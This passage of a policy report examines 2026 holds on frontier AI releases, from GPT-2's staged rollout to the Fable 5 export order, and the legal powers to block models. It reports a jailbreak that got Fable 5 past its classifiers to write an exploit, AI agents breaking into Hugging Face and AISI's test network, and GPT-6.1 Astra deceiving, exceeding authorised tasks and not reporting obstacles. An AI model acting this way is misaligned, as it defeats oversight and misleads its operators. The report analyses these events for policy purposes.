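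It is best to ask companies for statements that could turn out to be false, which could include forecast dates, a predicted score on an outside test, or a claimed success rate for a filter. Spot-checking a few such claims takes much less work than redoing the whole analysis. SB 53 already bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Without that exception, a company would avoid making forecasts because it could be fined for an honest mistake.

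Documents also have some value when things go wrong. California's case against OpenAI relies partly on the contrast between what the company publicly said about its testing and what allegedly happened. But this helps only after the harm, and if nobody competent read the required documents, most of the objection to requiring them would hold.

### Would it favour large firms?

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, critics argued that the law's requirements could burden developers and hold back innovation. A start-up cannot spread the cost of lawyers and risk analysts over many products, as a large company can. Large companies may also end up writing the standards that their smaller competitors have to meet.

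The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that the law leaves room for experimentation while still giving the state the data it needs. The revenue threshold exempts smaller companies from most of the requirements, and the computing threshold already excludes nearly all start-ups. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, training with 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. Even a $1 million threat model would add less than 1% to that cost. A start-up that adapts somebody else's model also seems to fall outside the law, because a frontier developer is defined by how much computing it has used or intends to use.

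These exemptions reduce the burden but leave some risk. A small company could remove the safeguards from a large open-weight model without having to analyse the result. The California Legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be necessary. The EU code allows simpler compliance for small and medium-sized companies. This is sensible for reporting but harder to defend for the analysis, because the damage a model can do depends little on its maker's revenue.

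A mandate could cost small developers less without lowering the standard if the testing centre published template safety cases for the most common harms and ran the expensive tests itself. A small developer would then have to analyse only how its own model differs from the template. New York's levy needs similar care, because the law divides the office's costs into "pro rata shares" without specifying the basis. An equal split would charge the newest large developer as much as the biggest.

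## What happened when releases were held back?

The 2026 holds came from an export-control letter, an informal government request and companies' own decisions, not from the frontier AI laws in Europe, California or New York. Most do not fit the definition of an embargo well. The government withdrew Fable 5 after it had gone on sale, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without giving a date for its return, and Anthropic's latest delay concerns training rather than release. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, is the only case old enough for the fear behind it to be judged in hindsight.

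### GPT-2 in 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continued whatever text a user gave it. The company decided on its own to publish only a small version, because it worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing.

OpenAI held back the full model for 264 days. The February version had 124 million parameters, or weights. OpenAI then released versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, on 5 November.

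In the meantime, OpenAI shared the larger versions with several research groups. Researchers at Cornell studied whether readers believed the models' text. A team at the Middlebury Institute looked at what extremists could do with the models, and others worked on bias and on detecting machine-written text.

Outsiders were also building their own copies. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June that he had trained a model of the same size and would publish it, but he changed his mind after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere. In August two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published one. That was 189 days after OpenAI's announcement, within the four to seven months that Shevlane estimated for a comparable model to become available. OpenAI withheld its own full model for another 75 days, which can have given very little protection.

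OpenAI published a review, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, alongside the full GPT-2 model. Readers in the Cornell study gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter one. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output. The Middlebury team found that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda, but OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

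Those credibility scores are the best argument for releasing in stages. They are a crude measure of uplift from one stage to the next, and the last step added only 0.19 points, so OpenAI had some evidence that publishing the full model would change little. The absence of misuse is much harder to interpret, because the delay may have given people time to prepare or the model may never have been very dangerous.

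Leahy's change of mind shows that a conversation can persuade another developer not to release a copy when that developer is one student who shares the concern. Not everyone was persuaded, and one published copy was enough to defeat the purpose of holding the model back.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Both were offline by Friday night.

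The government's letter gave no details of the threat, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company inferred that officials were worried about a jailbreak, which is prompting that gets around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software flaws and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit a flaw.

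Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs how the decision came about. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials on Thursday night, and at least five other companies called between then and Friday morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes at 1 p.m. to take both versions down. The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government several times about the planned release and nobody had objected.

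Few people seem to have had a say in the order. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order had received no interagency review and required none.

The order barred foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans.

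The government lifted the order after 18 days, and Fable 5 came back the next day, 1 July. Some users got Mythos 5 back sooner, because the government approved access for a set of US organisations on 26 June, after 14 days.

Anthropic used the time to argue its case and to make a repair. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes tests in which several weaker models found the same flaws that Fable 5 had found for Amazon. Every model the company tried could write the same exploit, including Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. If those tests are right, the jailbreak gave attackers no uplift.

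Anthropic screens conversations with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look dangerous. As a margin of safety, it sets them to block many requests that are probably innocent too, so a jailbreak can be real and still harmless. Anthropic made this margin unusually wide for Fable 5. According to the company, Amazon's method got the model to do routine defensive work that falls within the margin, but did not unlock its dangerous abilities.

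An administration official disagreed, telling Axios that other models did not worry them because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. This makes some sense, since a gap in the safeguards of a very capable model could matter more than the same gap in a weak one. But the argument is about what somebody might find next, which the Amazon report could not settle. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the report after Anthropic shared it with her, thought the government's response was far out of line with its contents.

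While the hold was still on, Mowshowitz argued in *AI #173* that the fix officials wanted was impossible, because the Amazon "jailbreak" consisted of asking the model to repair some code, and a model that can repair a flaw must be able to detect it. Anthropic trained a new classifier anyway. The company says the classifier blocks this technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more innocent requests during ordinary programming. Mowshowitz was wrong that nothing could satisfy the government, but the extra false alarms suggest he was right about the harm to ordinary use.

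Lutnick withdrew the controls after what he called an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. "Diversion" is the export-control term for goods reaching people who should not have them. He also wrote that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively, according to DW. Sexton's complaint that the government never explained what had changed is therefore a little too strong, although outsiders cannot tell from Anthropic's promise which risk had gone away.

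Anthropic made fuller commitments. It will give government testers early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, and will notify officials quickly about serious jailbreaks. It also started work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for judging how bad a jailbreak is. The draft has four criteria: how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easily somebody could discover it. By Anthropic's tests, the Amazon method would have scored close to zero on the first criterion.

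If such a scale had been in place on 11 June, the argument could have been about a number. Instead, a source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. If that is true, the hold punished Anthropic's attitude as much as it reduced a danger, and the company could have made the same repair while still selling the model.

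### GPT-5.6 in June and July 2026

The government next intervened in the last week of June, before GPT-5.6 was released, when it asked OpenAI to give the model to a short list of trusted partners first. According to Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, this was the first time it had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

The threat was again hacking. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that officials feared foreign militaries or intelligence services could exploit the software flaws that such models find. But in OpenAI's tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack without producing a complete working attack by itself, so OpenAI placed it below the Critical level in its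 safety framework.

The request grew out of conversations with the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy. OpenAI agreed to it, so the decision was formally the company's, but chief executive Sam Altman told his staff that the government was "approving access customer by customer". That made this hold stricter than an ordinary staged release, in which the developer picks the customers.

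The hold on OpenAI's new model lasted 13 days, from 26 June to 9 July. McNeal (2026) wrote in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, at the start of the hold, that OpenAI seemed to expect it to last a couple of weeks. It was therefore the only hold of 2026 that ended roughly when people had been led to expect.

The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet* cites a Bloomberg report that 20 partners got access through Amazon's cloud service, and OpenAI continued testing with them. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the preview was meant to test whether the safeguards constrained misuse and whether legitimate users could still do their work. A small group of approved partners can test the effect on legitimate work fairly well, but they are poor stand-ins for criminals, and OpenAI relied on other methods to test for misuse.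 It had used more than 700,000 hours of computing, measured on a standard AI chip, to search automatically for jailbreaks that work across many kinds of request. The search would take about a month on 1,000 such chips.

The hold ended when the White House cleared the launch after technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). He also called the government's technical abilities impressive, though he had an obvious reason to be polite. Without a list of the changes, outsiders can't tell whether they needed 13 days or whether OpenAI would have made them anyway.

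Administratively, the hold went much better than the Fable 5 order. Partners kept their access, no customer lost a product they were already using, and the company knew roughly how long it would wait. OpenAI still objected to the method. It called the hold a short-term step and wrote that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders. The hold also covered only one route to harm. Vetting customers does not prevent incidents like the one that same month, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from inside a test.

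### GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026

Reuters reported on 28 September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety work at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

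As far as anybody knows, OpenAI decided this itself, and it gave no date for the model's return. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that the new model took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated office work and scored about the same on most other alignment tests. In two tests, it more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work, such as a missing file.

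OpenAI's decision to hold back the model is the strongest sign so far that a company will act on a bad test result when a launch is close. OpenAI gave up little, however, because a replacement was only weeks behind the planned date. Shelving a model with nothing to replace it would be stronger evidence. Holding back a model deals with the danger that somebody tested for, but the next model may bring a different one. Two months after OpenAI held back one model over its behaviour, customers had its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which took over AISI's hardened test network and which OpenAI itself rates Critical for hacking.

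### Anthropic's six-week delay in November 2026

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published on Amodei's personal website on 30 November, called for laws to slow the development of frontier AI and listed steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily. The step that made headlines was a delay of at least six weeks to the company's next model.

The paragraph, reproduced on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), is about pretraining, the long first phase of training. Several news reports described the pause as a delay to a release, but the model that Anthropic is holding back does not exist yet.

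Amodei wrote that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, and above all more time to protect the model's weights. He did not name a specific incident. Protecting the weights matters for embargoes because even a legally binding embargo cannot stop someone who steals them from using or releasing the model.

Anthropic itself decided to delay the release of its next AI model. The delay runs from November to January, and the company may extend it if progress is too slow. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

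Amodei called the six-week sacrifice "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between a ninth and a quarter of the lead over Chinese developers. But a company that starts training six weeks late does not have to release the model six weeks late, because it can shorten other stages to catch up.

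The essay also mentions two holds that look much more like embargoes. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. It had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. Unlike the Fable 5 order, the release pause has a stated condition for ending. But the quoted passage gives no dates and doesn't name the models, so an outsider cannot check whether the condition was met.

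Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei suggests perhaps 60 to 90 days as a general rule for significantly more powerful models, so Anthropic's own wait is less than a quarter of that.

### Publicity, or too few chips?

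People have doubted the reasons for such holds since GPT-2, when other researchers accused OpenAI of advertising its model by calling it dangerous. More money was at stake in 2026. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November after a record offering that raised $81 billion. Eleven days later Amodei announced the training delay, and the shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points to similar timing in June, when Anthropic called on the major laboratories to slow down or pause only days after it reportedly filed for the offering.

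The company also faced criticism. More than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day of the stock market debut, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe laboratory.

This shows that Anthropic had something to gain from looking careful, but not that it delayed the release for appearances' sake. One morning's share price is weak evidence, particularly as rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough against encryption had been circulating that weekend. Still, the rise undercuts the idea that holding back a release must hurt a listed company.

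One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would use its chips for the later phases of training, as it would have done anyway. Anthropic could then call an ordinary gap in its schedule a pause. Moving staff to security work does not rule this out, because the chips can stay in use meanwhile.

Capacity was also limited in the summer. When Fable 5 came back, most subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on it, and after a week they had to pay extra. OpenAI restricted a very fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol to selected customers while it added capacity. But both companies announced these limits alongside the safety measures, and did not need to hold back a release to excuse them.

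The two government interventions are the hardest to explain as publicity. Anthropic had already launched Fable 5 before the order, which it fought publicly. OpenAI agreed to wait, but said on the first day that it disliked the arrangement. The motive is less clear for GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI admitted that the model deceives people, which is poor advertising, but it also badly needed to appear careful after the Hugging Face break-in.

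On Anthropic's delay, another commenter pointed out that the company had taken several steps against its own interests at once. A third thought that a mostly fake pause would lose trust for very little gain, and a fourth expected that an insider would reveal one. Mowshowitz (2026) is more guarded in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances leave it little choice in ways that are not obvious.

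Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including METR, access similar to that of its employees. They could settle this question by comparing the training schedule from before the decision with actual chip use between November and January, and publish a one-line answer. Until somebody does that, the delay deserves some credit for moving staff but little for the six weeks themselves.

### What the cases cannot show

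None of these holds has a comparison case. To measure what a hold achieves, a researcher would want two similar models, one delayed and one not, and a count of the attacks that followed. The closest case is from June 2026, when Fable 5 was offline while weaker models that could do what Amazon had demonstrated stayed on sale. That comparison is some evidence about whether the order made sense, but not about what else people might have done with Fable 5.

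Even with a good comparison, it would be hard to detect the effect of the holds because they were so short. In the invented ransomware example, the model with its safeguards added $56 million of harm a year, at $10 million per successful attack. This amounts to 5.6 extra attacks a year, or about 0.3 in 19 days, the length of the hold on Fable 5. A hold that short would most likely not prevent a single attack, even if the danger were as large as estimated in the threat model. A quiet three weeks is therefore not evidence that a hold was pointless or that it worked.

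The drawbacks of a hold, on the other hand, are visible immediately. Customers lose a tool, foreign employees cannot use their own company's model, and programmers run into more refusals. People who judge a hold by its visible effects will tend to judge it too harshly.

The reasons given for holding back releases come mostly from the people with the most at stake. Anthropic ran the tests which showed that Fable 5 had added nothing, and the public learned from Anthropic's announcement that the government's testers had judged its safeguards favourably. The government's side comes largely from officials who spoke anonymously, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had published neither the order nor the reason for it. The information about GPT-6.1 Astra comes from OpenAI and one newspaper's reporting.

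The cases below are also limited to holds that a company announced, a government imposed or somebody leaked. Developers probably postpone launches for safety reasons fairly often without telling anyone, and those delays may be longer, shorter or better justified than these.

### Durations and outcomes

| Case | What the hold covered | Who decided | Length | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
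| GPT-2, 2019 | The larger versions of the model | OpenAI | 264 days for the full model | Full release, 75 days after outsiders published a copy |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | All access, three days after launch | US Commerce Department | 18 days until the order ended, 19 until users returned | Back on sale with a stricter classifier and new promises to the government |
| Mythos 5, June 2026 | All access, including trusted partners | US Commerce Department | 14 days for some US organisations, longer for others | Gradual return to partners |
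| GPT-5.6, June to July 2026 | Public access, while approved partners used the model | OpenAI, at the government's request | 13 days | Public release after changes that nobody has listed |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | A launch planned for October | OpenAI | No end date | Shelved, with GPT-6.2 Astra released in November |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | The start of pretraining | Anthropic | At least six weeks | Still waiting on 5 December 2026 |

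## Who can stop a release, and within what limits?

As of December 2026, no US law gives anyone specific authority to decide whether a frontier model may go on sale. The Commerce Department has still stopped one model with an export-control letter, and the White House has delayed another by asking for a delay. The European Commission has had an explicit power to restrict models since August. Three bills in Congress would create a similar US power. They differ most on whether a developer must wait for permission or may go ahead unless someone stops it.

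### Four possible deciders

| | What it knows | What it gains from speed or delay | To whom it answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | The most, including what its own staff see in daily use | Speed brings revenue; delay mainly helps its reputation | Its board and investors, and courts after harm |
| External auditor | What the developer shows it, and how other clients compare | Repeat business favours speed; fear of losing a licence favours caution | Whoever pays it and whoever licenses it |
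| Civilian regulator | What companies report and what its own tests find | Little from speed; blame if an approved model does harm | Elected politicians and courts |
| National security agency | Secret intelligence about attackers | Delay can give it a powerful tool before others have it | The head of government and a few legislators, mostly in secret |

The best argument for letting the developer decide whether to release a model is that it knows the model best, and OpenAI did shelve GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests. But the employees who know most also depend on the company for their jobs. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had fired three employees by early October. One of them believed they were fired for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests" of the company. OpenAI may have had other reasons, but a system that relies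 on staff to object has to protect them when they do.

Nobody in Congress proposes to let an auditor block a release alone. Under the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a licensed auditor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. Victims of a catastrophe could sue the auditor only for wilful misconduct, but it could lose its licence if models it passed turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had warned the developer and the developer did nothing. The auditor therefore has more reason to list every weakness it can think of than to say which ones matter.

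How evaluators are paid is also a problem. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a clause in a draft bill circulated by Anthropic that lets developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results. That stops developers from paying for a pass, but they could still hire a more lenient evaluator next time. By contrast, the trade group NetChoice told the Washington Examiner, in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, that aggressive audits could expose trade secrets. Confidentiality rules can deal with most of that risk, as they do for financial auditors.

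A civilian regulator has no customers to please, but it tends to be too cautious. It will face an inquiry if it approves a model that later helps to kill people, but few people will notice if it delays a harmless model by two months. Its information is also limited, and the small Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would struggle to review every release. Even so, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that with about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private auditing industry from nothing. A bill from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides would let federal evaluators ask developers for internal figures on how much of their AI research is done by AI, which would give the regulator some of the information it lacks.

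The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the US government's most sensitive networks, probably knows more about hacking than any civilian body. It also breaks into foreign systems, so it can use the same software flaws it would want American companies to fix. An agency with early access to a model that finds such flaws has a reason to prolong that access.

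A civilian regulator is the least bad choice for the final decision, because courts and the public can normally read its reasons. The security agency can advise it about attackers, and the auditor can check the developer's evidence. Under the July FRONTIER text, the Secretary of Commerce decides but has to consult an expert, the new Under Secretary for AI Security. The Secretary can act against that official's advice, or decline to act when the official wants a hold.

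### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, ten days before his Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the NSA consults other officials and then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Only hacking ability matters, so a model that could help somebody design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

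Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder for a developer to train a model that stays just below the threshold, but also makes launches harder to plan. The order lets developers ask whether a model still under development will qualify, but agencies share their assessments only "as appropriate".

Under the order, developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it. The public may wait longer. The government also helps choose the partners. The order does not specify what happens if the tests go badly.

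An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and some companies wanted 14. Industry representatives argued that the longer period would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Trump was due to sign a draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. BGR calls the final order a scaled-back version, while Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls it nearly identical to a draft that leaked on 22 May. Both can be right, since changing 90 days to 30 barely alters the text but cuts the period by two thirds.

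The number of days may matter less than the argument over it suggests, because what the government can learn in a month depends mostly on the tests it has ready on the first day. A model can finish AISI's hardest hacking test in less than a day, so even 14 days is enough to run a test that already exists. Building that test took more than 90 days.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for new models. This does not rule out such a requirement, because Congress can still create one and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including export control. A further clause says that nobody can enforce the order in court, so if the government kept a model for 45 days, the developer could not sue on the basis of the 30-day limit.

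The framework that the order called for followed in August, but the administration did not publish it. It leaves out open-weight models. Developers can therefore submit a model for testing if they plan to sell access through their own servers, where they can still withdraw it, but the framework does not cover open-weight releases, which nobody can undo. One possible reason is that Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models and would be unlikely to give them to the NSA before release, though that does not explain why the framework also leaves out American ones.

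### How voluntary was it?

BGR considers a voluntary framework a workable starting point. The arrangement is legally voluntary, but the companies had seen what could happen to one that refused. OpenAI agreed to hold back GPT-5.6 two weeks after the Fable 5 order, although it disliked the method.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a licensing law would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. The legal site Lawfare titled its analysis of the order and its background "AI Governance by Phone Call". Neither source proves that every developer felt compelled to comply, and a company may have other reasons to want government testers, such as access to classified knowledge about attackers. Still, a request puts considerable pressure on a developer when it comes from a government that has recently shut down a competitor's product.

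This arrangement's one real advantage is speed. Officials withdrew Fable 5 within about a day of Amazon's first call. But nobody had to write down what the danger was, which evidence supported it or what would end the hold. Even supporters of a stronger power dislike the improvisation. While promoting a bill that would require developers to be able to shut their models down, the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu complained that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law".

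### Three bills in Congress

All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sponsors | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Two Democrats and one Republican in the House |
| If the government does nothing | The model stays off the market | The developer may release it | The developer may release it if it meets federal standards |
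| Who tests | Independent private organisations | Independent private organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Stage in December 2026 | New bill | Revision of a July bill | Discussion draft |

The second row matters most, because a slow or understaffed regulator delays every model under MONITOR, including the safe ones, but lets every model through under FRONTIER, including the dangerous ones. MONITOR is a licence in the sense used earlier, while FRONTIER is closer to an embargo.

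Hashim and colleagues judge SAFE the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before it sold them, which would cover tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in. CAISI could also limit how fast capabilities grow, which goes well beyond holding a release. The emergency power is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The Secretary would get that power almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start, more than twice the time between Mythos Preview and GPT-6.2 Astra.

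The July version of FRONTIER sets out a procedure in more detail. Trahan has since revised the bill, and her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, is not formally on the new version, so parts of this may change. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) and the bill's text describe the following steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
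2. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it, and lapses after 45 days at the latest.
3. A final order requires a written finding with the facts and main reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a fresh finding.
4. Every order states what would end it. If the developer could remove the danger, the order describes how.
5. The developer can ask for a fast hearing before the department and then go to a federal court in Washington.

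The two kinds of order, used back to back, could delay a release for 135 days before the Secretary had to justify a renewal. The summary mentions no limit on the number of renewals, so a series of 90-day orders could still amount to a ban. Violators would face fines of up to $10 million per violation per day, which would deter large developers more than SB 53's $1 million fines.

The Secretary could limit an order to certain uses, customers or channels, so trusted partners could keep access while the public waited. The order would cover altered copies of the model and, by default, later models trained largely on the original model's answers. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so it would do little about a foreign company that had distilled the model independently.

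The bill is much less clear about what counts as an imminent catastrophic risk. It uses the same casualty and damage thresholds as SB 53 and defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". That could mean the risk is present as soon as a dangerous model is ready for release, or only when somebody is about to cause a disaster. Under the second reading, the Secretary could hardly ever stop a model before launch. Courts would have to decide which reading applies, unless Congress does so first.

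The Fable 5 order would probably have failed under either reading, because several weaker models could reproduce what Amazon had found. But the July text is ambiguous on this point. Help with a cyber weapon counts only if that help is "not publicly available", which might exclude anything a cheap public model can do. A separate exception covers information that people can already find, but only from sources other than such AI models.

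Anthropic's draft bill has a similar threshold, limited to biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developer's control. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the bill would be weaker than FRONTIER and might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. The second claim is plausible if the new law replaced the looser powers used in June. Whether that would be a fault depends on how much one trusts the officials who hold those powers.

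Opinion in Washington on overriding state AI laws has shifted quickly. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that combined a power to block models with an override of state AI laws. The July FRONTIER bill would also have stopped states from adding their own duties on auditing and catastrophic risk. In *What They're Saying*, a collection of supporters' comments from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the research institute AVERI asked that state laws stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. None of the three bills under consideration in December would override stronger state laws.

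### What the European Commission can do

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission escalating powers over general-purpose models. The Commission can demand documents and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the model and its source code. It can then require the company to comply with the Act, add safeguards, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw it. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these powers with the fines described earlier.

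The Commission can require extra safeguards only after an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The Act does not repeat that test for restricting or withdrawing a model. Those measures only have to be "necessary and appropriate", although EU law separately requires measures to be proportionate. The Commission must state its exact grounds and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond. The company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

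The Act sets no end date for a restriction, so the power resembles a product recall more than an embargo. The power is also better suited to use after release than before it, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on sale. It is debatable how far this exemption covers a company's heavy internal use of a finished model.

The Commission's incentives also differ from Washington's. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so the EU would lose little AI revenue by delaying a release. But European businesses and defenders would lose access to the model, while attackers elsewhere could keep using it.

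### Proof, reasons and appeal

Evidence about a new model is usually limited, so the outcome can depend on who has the burden of proof. The developer has to show that the model is safe enough under a licence, while the government has to show that it is dangerous under an emergency order. Expert estimates of the same harm differ so widely that the side with the burden of proof will often lose.

Developers could bear the burden of proof, since they have the evidence and keep the profits. Drug makers already do, but a drug has a stated use and doctors can measure the health of the patients who take it, whereas nobody can test everything a general-purpose model might do. A developer that had to rule out every catastrophe might never release anything. The July FRONTIER bill puts the burden on the Secretary, which protects developers better but gives them a reason not to look for problems. A sensible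 exception would let the government hold a model if its developer refuses to provide test results or access.

How sure the government should have to be before it holds a release depends on the cost of the hold and the harm it would prevent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hold costs the developer and its customers $500 million, and that a dangerous model would cause $10 billion of harm that the hold would prevent. The hold is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 5%, because 5% of $10 billion is $500 million. American civil courts normally require a claim to be more likely true than false. A judge who applied that standard would release a model with a 20% chance of being dangerous, although holding it would avoid $2 billion of expected harm.

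If repairs during the hold would prevent only a tenth of the harm, the break-even point rises to 50% and the ordinary standard is about right. The proper standard depends on what the delay will achieve as well as on how dangerous the model is. That supports a low standard for a short first order and a higher one for each renewal, together with evidence that the delay is useful. FRONTIER's preliminary determination and later written finding partly follow this approach. But under the July text, an order does not require an available fix, so the Secretary could hold a model without any plan for making it safer.

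An appeal also has to be quick. If a court took four months to hear a challenge to a 45-day order, the order would expire before the hearing. A developer also cannot answer evidence it has not seen, which is a problem if the evidence comes from the NSA's classified benchmark. Judges can read secret material in private, and lawyers with security clearances can argue about it, but both take time. An unclassified summary that names the ability and the test result would often be enough for the developer to respond.

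Companies have much weaker protection against export controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary rules for court review of agency decisions, although a company can still bring constitutional claims. The July FRONTIER bill would make its own procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk. An official could still try to use export controls by describing the same worry as a risk that the model will be diverted to foreigners.

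### Free speech and prior restraint

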